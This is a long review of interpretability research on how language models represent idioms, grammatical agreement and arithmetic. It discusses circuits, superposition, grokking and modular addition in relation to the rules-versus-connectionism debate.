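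*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) searched a model's activity for a combination of numbers that, when swapped between two sentences, changes the model's prediction in an expected way. According to a summary in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), seven kinds of filler-gap construction share a representation in Pythia-6.9B but contribute to it unequally. Common constructions such as questions act mainly as sources for rarer ones such as topicalisation, much as "a few days" supported "a beautiful five days".

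The swaps also worked better when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate. A single rule over a variable should work equally well whether or not the subjects match in this way, but Jackendoff's narrower schemas could work better when they do. The evidence therefore favours both Jackendoff's account and the connectionist one over a strict rule, but it is not enough to choose between them.

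### Whether models learn general patterns first

Jackendoff and connectionists might also differ over the order of learning. In Jackendoff's account, learners start with particular phrases and generalise later, but *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports the opposite order in small transformers.

They invented a language whose sentences contain a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 words. N, P and Q each divide into halves, and a word from the first half of N must go with words from the first halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q divide again, so each P word allows only ten of the 40 Q words. A learner could begin with these narrow groups and later notice what they have in common, or begin with the broad categories and divide them.

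On average, the 100 models followed the second course. In one model examined closely, the broad categories had separated by 24,000 training steps, the halves by 69,000 and the quarters by 134,000. At 15,000 steps, one model already ranked all 40 Q words above every other word for the last position, but it ranked some Q words that never followed the given P word above others that did. It had over-generalised, like a child who says "breaked", without first learning individual phrases cautiously.

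The result may depend on how much each distinction improved the models' predictions. Learning the broad category narrows the next word from about 170 possibilities to 40, while each later distinction only halves the number that remain, and training tends to pick up the largest improvement first. The invented language also had no exceptions and no phrases that occurred much more often than others, so memorising would have helped little. The models had little capacity for it either, with one layer and four numbers for each word. A large model trained on thousands of occurrences of "of course" might well learn the phrase before the general grammar of prepositions. The study shows that a network can learn an abstract pattern without first storing its instances, but not that language models usually do.

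### Separating memorised from shared weights

Unlike these studies, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compares memory with general abilities in the same model, although it doesn't test idioms or grammar. Its method depends on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move from their trained values in a particular direction.

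Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages and uses a different direction in its weights for each. Moving the weights along one of these directions ruins the model's recall of one passage but doesn't affect the other 999. If the curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest, the average over all the passages is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses a little, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Averaging therefore makes shared directions stand out, even though each memorised passage is more sensitive to its own direction.

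Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, using about 20 million tokens of text. They split the weights of its hidden units into components and ranked them by average curvature. In three late layers, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data exactly. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered less:

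| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues describe this as a mostly smooth decline from reasoning to memorisation, which the graded view predicts. The large gap before the last row could instead be evidence of a separate memory, but recitation is an unusually strict test. If an edit left a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would recite only about 8% of fifty-token passages without a mistake. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, because the model reproduced only 8.8% of the training passages even when a quarter of the tokens could differ. Still, one early mistake can make the rest of a passage diverge, so the scores probably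 exaggerate the gap.

Two other results make a clean division between memory and rules unlikely. The edit badly damaged arithmetic, which seems a typical case of applying rules. It also affected some facts much more than others. The model's accuracy in naming companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. How well a piece of knowledge survived may have depended on how often the model used the weights that carry it.

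Words-and-rules theory therefore fits the results worst, at least as an account of this model. But the results don't favour connectionism over Jackendoff, because in his theory, too, stored items grow stronger with use. A common schema could survive the edit and a rare idiom could disappear even if the model held both in the same format. The edit also might not harm idioms at all, because it changed layers 23 to 25, while the studies of idioms found that recall depends mainly on early layers.

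### An experiment that could compare them directly

No study seems to have intervened on both an idiom and a general grammatical pattern in the same model with the same method. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) applies one method to many constructions in the model RoBERTa, measuring how strongly the words in a sentence constrain one another. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) extends this approach to models trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, and finds that some represent many constructions well. But both studies measure the probabilities a model produces, which could be the same whether it stores idioms and grammar together or separately.

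A direct comparison would have to separate openness from frequency, because idioms are usually rare and general patterns common. Four kinds of item would do this:

| | Fixed phrase | Open pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Common | "of course" | plural -s |
| Rare | "kick the bucket" | "a beautiful five days" |

Researchers could use OLMo-2, since its public training data would let them count how often each idiom or pattern appears. They would measure how much more probability the model assigns to the right form than to a close alternative, such as "kick the bucket" over "kick the pail" or "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Then they would remove low-curvature weights in steps, from both early and late layers, and see which of these differences shrank.

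If words-and-rules theory is right, both fixed phrases should weaken and both open patterns should survive, however rare they are. If connectionists are right, the rare items should weaken most, but "a beautiful five days" should weaken less than an equally rare idiom because it shares weights with "a few days". Jackendoff would also expect rare items to weaken. To distinguish his view from the connectionists', researchers could find and disable the parts of the model that it needs for new instances, such as "an astonishing 200 pages". By the same reasoning as for the small past-tense network, a familiar instance that the model has stored whole, perhaps "a good five minutes", should survive if the pattern is a separate schema and weaken if it exists only in shared weights.

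## Whether a grammatical pattern sits in a few parts of a model or in many

Researchers can disable the parts of a model that handle a grammatical pattern only if they can find them, which is easier if there are few. They have traced some patterns in detail, including subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "is".

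Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, say that to make a verb agree with its subject, a model must register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information to the verb's position, and make the matching verb form more probable. Teams led by Giulianelli (2018) and Lakretz (2019) had already found parts of recurrent networks that did this. Recent work on transformers identifies these parts down to individual neurons.

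### Tracing the circuit in Llama

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some openings put another phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb form by taking the difference between the two forms' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

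The model has nearly 460,000 hidden neurons, so testing them one by one would be slow. Arora and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activation between "parents" and "parent" by the rate at which small changes in that activation shift the model's preference for "are". If a neuron's activation is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference, its estimated contribution is (2 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3.

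The second number is hard to determine because it varies with the activation. A common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with relevance patching, which freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their current values so that one calculation is enough. They then ranked the neurons by estimated contribution and took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit.

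These estimates only suggest which neurons matter, so the researchers tested the circuit in the original model. They set every neuron outside it to its average activation over many sentences, which removes what those neurons carry about the current sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right verb when only the circuit, no neurons or all neurons work normally. If these preferences are 4.0, 0.2 and 4.2, faithfulness is 3.8/4.0, or 95%. A second score, completeness, comes from the opposite test, in which the researchers average the circuit and leave everything else alone. If the preference then falls to 0.4, the score is 0.2/4.0, or 5%, and a perfect circuit would score 0. The second test matters because a model could have a spare mechanism that takes over when the first one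 fails.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and about 100 could control the verb. But the circuit is less simple when its connections are counted too. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

The number of parts that hold the same information also depends on what researchers treat as a part. Arora and colleagues first used the activations of the hidden neurons. They then used the weighted sums of these activations that each bank of neurons passes to the rest of the model, and the circuit was about 100 times larger. They suggest that this is because each hidden neuron applies its own non-linear function, which makes training more likely to align features with single neurons, while nothing similar applies to the sums.

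### Three features in two neurons

Many researchers had expected single neurons to be poor units for tracing circuits, because some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a neuron in an image model that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they could fully explain how polysemantic neurons arise. In their explanation, called superposition, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations.

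Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the feature's row and adds the results. If the text contains a plural noun but neither of the other features, the activations are 1 and 0. The totals are 1 for "plural noun" and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative totals gives the right answer.

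If the text contains a plural noun and is also in French, the two rows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The total for each of these features is about 0.5, so both look half present. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel and the network detects none of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar problem with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

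A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this. In the example, it would ideally have three units, one for each feature. It would represent the activations 0.5 and 0.87 as "plural noun" plus "French text", and could rebuild them by adding those two rows. Researchers don't specify the features; they only train the network to rebuild the activations accurately with few active units. Without the limit on active units, it could copy each neuron to its own unit and reveal nothing new.

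Solinsky and Pakhomov used autoencoders to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The autoencoders have 32 units for every number they rebuild, and set all but the most active units to zero. The researchers found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed these features from "men" in "the men in the park", the model preferred singular verbs such as "is". Adding the features to singular nouns had the opposite effect.

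The corresponding singular features were less effective. The model seems to mark plural nouns and use a singular verb when there is no mark. Larger models from Google and Meta gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features on plural nouns that had no effect on the verb, so finding a feature for grammatical number doesn't show that the model uses it for agreement.

Earlier studies needed fewer autoencoder units than neurons to explain agreement, but Arora and colleagues found that this difference disappeared once they used the hidden neurons' activations and relevance patching. Neurons are also part of the model itself, while an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly and can distort the features. For instance, an autoencoder might develop a special unit for "children", and its general plural unit might then stop responding to that word. This would look like a division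 between rules and exceptions even if the model had none.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in copies of Pythia-1b saved throughout its training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model chose the right verb for both phrases in 99.0% of pairs like "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". At first, this behaviour depended on many scattered neurons. By step 8,000, the 42 highest-ranked neurons at the subject accounted for at least half of the effect, and by step 18,000 only 21 were needed. The number was back up to 41 at step 50,000, but 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the final group.

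The attention heads that carried the information also changed. Two heads in the last layer carried most of it early on, and a head two layers below later replaced them. The researchers also studied ten existing copies of a smaller model, each trained from different random starting weights. In these copies too, the main heads changed after the copies had learned agreement. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed these changes.

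Yao and colleagues then identified the main route in the fully trained Pythia-1b. It consists of one attention head and 18 of the roughly 115,000 hidden neurons in the layers they searched. Ten of the 18 neurons are active at the subject, the head carries the information forward, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

The intact model gave the right verb about 32 times the probability of the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activity with its average, the ratio fell to about two. When they copied the circuit's activity from "the keys to the cabinet" into "the key to the cabinet", or the reverse, the wrong verb became about ten times as probable as the right one. On the logarithmic scale they used, this shift was 83% as large as the shift from changing the noun itself.

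The circuit also worked in sentences with relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb. It is only part of the mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition "to" also carry grammatical number. The researchers excluded the first layer's neurons at the subject because disabling them damaged the model generally, but those neurons may be the ones that first identify the noun as plural.

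The neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's conclusion that only the plural has a mark. Yao and colleagues' models also preferred singular verbs after every subject early in training, before they had learned agreement. They may therefore have learned agreement by learning when to override that preference.

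Rumelhart and McClelland's network represented the past-tense pattern only in the weights it used for particular verbs. Pythia-1b has a separate mechanism for grammatical number, since the same few neurons serve many nouns and verbs, and this is closer to Jackendoff's view. But the circuit developed through gradual training and kept changing long after the model had mastered agreement, as connectionists would expect. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit formed from whatever features were useful and then served as a scaffold for the later, smaller one.

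The attention head's output at each word is a list of 256 numbers, but a single direction in that output accounts for nearly the whole effect. As with Kim and Lee's vowel direction, grammatical number could therefore be distributed in Smolensky's sense and still have one well-defined place in the model.

### The same heads in many languages

If a model's agreement circuit depended on the sound or spelling of particular endings, unrelated languages should need different circuits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in six models. Verbs agree with their subjects in 24 of these languages. In four others, including Chinese, the tested verb forms don't change with the subject. English is in between, with "I walk" but "she walks".

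In each prompt, they asked for the present tense of a verb and ended with a pronoun and the beginning of the verb. They took two prompts with different pronouns, such as "I" and "she", and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to the other. They used the effect on the verb's ending to measure how much each head mattered and to map the important heads for each language.

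The maps for languages with agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled the maps for languages without it. The English map was closer to the first group when the verb needed an -s. In languages with agreement, the important heads gave the pronoun about 29% of their attention, compared with 18% in the other languages. In an earlier study, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a single head in Google's Gemma 2B that carries information about grammatical number in both English and Spanish.

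Analogy between word forms doesn't easily explain this, because unrelated languages have few endings in common. Something more abstract, such as fetching the subject's person and number, must be at least partly shared. But similar maps show only that important heads are in similar places. Gidi and colleagues checked what the heads do by comparing how they divide their attention between the pronoun, the verb and everything else, which is a coarse test. Their prompts also read like grammar exercises, so the models may work differently in ordinary text.

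The study also covers only how information moves between words. A model could use a general operation to fetch the subject's number and still rely on memory for the verb form. This would suit English, since "is" and "are" have to be learned separately while "walk" and "walks" follow a pattern. The question of whether agreement is a rule may therefore have different answers for the two steps.

### Whether most neurons have one job

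Agreement might be unusually easy to find in single neurons. But in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues more broadly that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition.

In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimates from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts "neuron poles", where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In the example above, neuron 2 stands for French when positive and computer code when negative, so it would count as two poles with one job each.

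The 90% figure applies to individual poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs could be unrelated.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata noticed that both images contain a pointed V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

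Other neurons are harder to summarise in one phrase. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches. The neuron comes to detect each new case because it is related to one the neuron already detects, whereas in superposition a network puts unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

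The essay also describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

A neuron responding to different things does not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction, and a comment on it describes a hypothetical neuron that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. Entropy, a physical quantity, rises in both cases, but someone who had never heard of it might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

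### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The standard matters because researchers have no agreed definition of a single-meaning neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does not formally define one and uses indirect measures instead. For language models, one measure is how concentrated a neuron's effect is on a few words in the vocabulary. A neuron that produced both "diy" and "do it yourself" might score badly on this measure even if a person thought the two were the same concept.

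A better test of a description is whether it predicts new cases. "V shape" does well because it correctly predicts a response to a fox's face and no response to a snail's shell. "Iy" does badly because nobody could predict "do it yourself" from it. A longer description could cover all three cases, but a researcher could write one for almost any mixture after seeing the examples. Arora and colleagues used neuron descriptions selected by a predictive test. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate descriptions, and the developers kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the neuron's activations.

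Comparisons with earlier results need similar care. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Better tools probably explain part of the increase, but a looser standard could also contribute. Mowshowitz warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because those figures come from different models and methods.

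Nanda also worries that understanding many neurons may not fully explain a model, because neurons can have different effects in combination. Yao and colleagues' circuit has a mild version of this problem. Some of its neurons lower the probability of the right verb, and their role makes sense only alongside the neurons that raise it.

### A graded category in one neuron

Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, this would not show that they contain rules. The "iy" neuron has a central case and others linked to it by a chain of associations. "Diy" shares letters with "iy" and a meaning with "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. No single operation over a variable covers all three. Jackendoff's account of learning doesn't fit well either, since a schema keeps what its instances have in common and replaces the rest with a variable. The neuron looks more like the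 graded categories connectionists describe, except that it is in one place.

Arora and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The group they labelled "Dallas" contains two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. Changing their activity changed the model's answer, so Llama seems to have handled Dallas partly through neurons that respond to similar places.

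The agreement neurons could implement a rule or represent a graded category. If they implement a rule for plural subjects, they should respond the same way to "keys", "people" and "wugs". If they represent a graded category, their activations should be lower for nouns that are less like familiar plurals. Yao and colleagues' main results can't distinguish these possibilities because they are averages over single-token nouns, which would normally exclude an invented word like "wugs".

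By the end of training, the model's accuracy had fallen from 99.0% to 94.8%, and the remaining errors were all in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets". A rule based only on the subject would not produce these errors, but a graded system in which both nouns influence the verb would. The model could also have a strict rule and sometimes apply it to the wrong noun. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could copy the activity of the subject neurons from "keys" into sentences with other subjects, including invented ones, and see whether the effect on the verb depends on how familiar the new subject is.

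## Whether networks learn arithmetic as one procedure or as many shortcuts

Addition has one correct rule and no exceptions, so researchers can compare what happens inside a network with a known standard. This is harder with grammar, because linguists often disagree about what the rules are. If the numbers are small, researchers can also check the network's answer to every possible addition problem. A network that adds correctly might have memorised the answers, might apply one procedure to every pair of numbers, or might combine many shortcuts that each narrow down the answer, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum".

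### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Each number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that 20 comes after 19, or even that the units stand for quantities.

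During training, the network learns to place each number on five circles. On each circle, adding 1 to a number moves it by a fixed angle, w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network represents the number a on each circle by the cosine and sine of the angle wa.

At frequency 14, each step is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6°. Leaving out complete turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.99 and 0.14 for 20. Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

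$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb=(-0.77)(-0.99)-(0.64)(0.14)=0.67$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb=(0.64)(-0.99)+(-0.77)(0.14)=-0.74$$

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, which is where 7 lies on this circle. (The four products are the ones in Smolensky's tensor product of the two points.) The network then scores every possible answer c by how close it is to this position:

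$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 7. But 15 is only 3.2° from 7 on this circle and scores 0.998, so a single frequency barely separates them. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually further apart on others, so the network adds the scores from all five. The table gives each frequency equal weight, which is a simplification.

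| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased its error, while removing everything except these five reduced the error by 70%. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with values from fitted formulas did not change accuracy.

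The network therefore treats every pair of numbers alike, as a rule does, although its code for each number is distributed. It learned this rule even though each variable has 113 input units. But its problem was easier than Marcus's copying problem, because each number occurred about 34 times in each position during training. If 20 had never occurred, the network could not have learned where 20 belongs on the circles.

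### A sudden change with a gradual cause

The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on problems it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this kind of delayed generalisation "grokking". From the outside, the network appears to switch suddenly from memorising answers to using a rule.

Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do if its output contained only the five frequencies it used at the end of training, and how well it would do on the training problems without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising, and its answers did not depend on the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training problems depended on them more and more, while its performance on new problems hardly changed. The sudden improvement on new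 problems came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers.

The likely reason is weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The general mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it once it works. The networks did not generalise without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, they generalised without a delay. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as competition between two circuits. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

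This weakens an argument on each side of the past-tense debate. A child who starts using -ed within a few months may have been developing the mechanism for much longer, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't show that a rule appeared suddenly. But gradual learning isn't evidence against rules, since this network acquired an exact rule gradually. Researchers could define the measurements only after they had understood the finished network, however, and could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

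In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how imprecise neurons can produce an exact answer. They studied a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each of its neurons settles on one frequency, usually the one that was strongest and best aligned in its random starting weights. A single neuron also gives some support to wrong answers, but the neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around its circle, so these errors cancel when the network adds up their contributions. Only the group as a whole therefore carries out the rule. It is less clear why training produces circles, which *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says earlier work had not fully explained.

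### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seemed to solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure described above the "Clock" because it adds angles. They also describe an alternative, the "Pizza", which averages the two points.

A clock face shows how a network can add by averaging. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints are all on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so a network can determine the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on.

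The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The further apart the numbers are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the smaller the gap between the network's score for the right answer and its scores for the others. The Pizza score for an answer is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

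Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention heads and seemed to use the Clock. The other always gave both numbers equal attention. When the researchers removed all but one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. This second network answered 33% of problems correctly with one circle and 91% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Clock network answered every problem correctly with three circles.

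*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In the example above, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 7 from 15 or 112, so it narrows the answer to a group of numbers. Other frequencies narrow it to different groups, and the correct answer is the number common to all the groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and most of the networks they trained followed this pattern.

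Much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they found that the activity reaching the hidden neurons formed the same disc of midpoints in both networks, and they conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. If so, the trigonometric identities correctly describe what Nanda and colleagues' network computes but may not describe each step it takes. Whether two networks use the same procedure also depends on how detailed the description is, so the question of whether a network has "the" rule for addition may have no single answer.

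### Narrow heuristics in language models

These small networks learned only addition, whereas a language model learns it from ordinary text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general algorithm or memorising whole problems.

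They first found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, where hidden neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations on the kind of faithfulness score used for subject-verb agreement. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for most of this performance. But the researchers tested the circuit only on problems the model answered correctly, so the score doesn't measure how well the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

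Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to such types. A few rough patterns can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those that end in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only 158.

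To test whether the model uses these heuristics, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the type, and by less on other problems. If the model used a single rule for addition, there would be no reason to expect this difference. The model's mistakes also suggest that it relies on partial mechanisms. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

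Pythia-6.9B also showed no sign of a late switch from memory to a rule. Its heuristics developed gradually from the earliest stage the researchers examined, and were already the main source of correct answers then. However, people chose the types after looking at the neurons, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a type to qualify, so the labels may make the neurons seem more separate than they are.

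### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number by its position on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 36 and 76 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10 because they end in the same digit. The line and a circle together form a helix, along which the numbers increase.

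To check that GPT-J uses this helical code, researchers gave it one problem and replaced its activity for the first number with activity from another problem. This raised the score of the other problem's answer by 8.34. Using a formula for the helix instead of the real activity raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general statistical summary with as many components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. The helix was a less complete description for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

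The model's activity just before the answer also fits a helix for the sum. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices together, hidden neurons in layers 14 to 18 create the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems with 1% of its neurons working normally and the rest held at their averages. Replacing the inputs to those working neurons with values calculated from the helices preserved about 75% of their performance.

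The researchers call this method the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. This gap matters more given the later doubts about the Clock in small networks. The evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they add with them. On all 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

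### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The researchers trained a separate network to reproduce the output of the model's hidden neurons using features that are easier to interpret, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then drew an attribution graph for a particular problem, showing the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

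For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main kinds of path. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The last-digit path relies on what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, which respond to particular combinations such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose that a feature receives an input x(a) from the first number and y(b) from the second, and becomes active if their total is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However, adding up the inputs gives the same result for both pairs of problems:

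$$[x(1)+y(4)]+[x(2)+y(3)]=[x(1)+y(3)]+[x(2)+y(4)]$$

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also respond to a wrong problem. A model can avoid this by first detecting narrower combinations and then grouping those with the same result.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of some features in the model itself. Reversing the feature for a number that ends in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But the matching change to the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, though the graph can't predict every answer.

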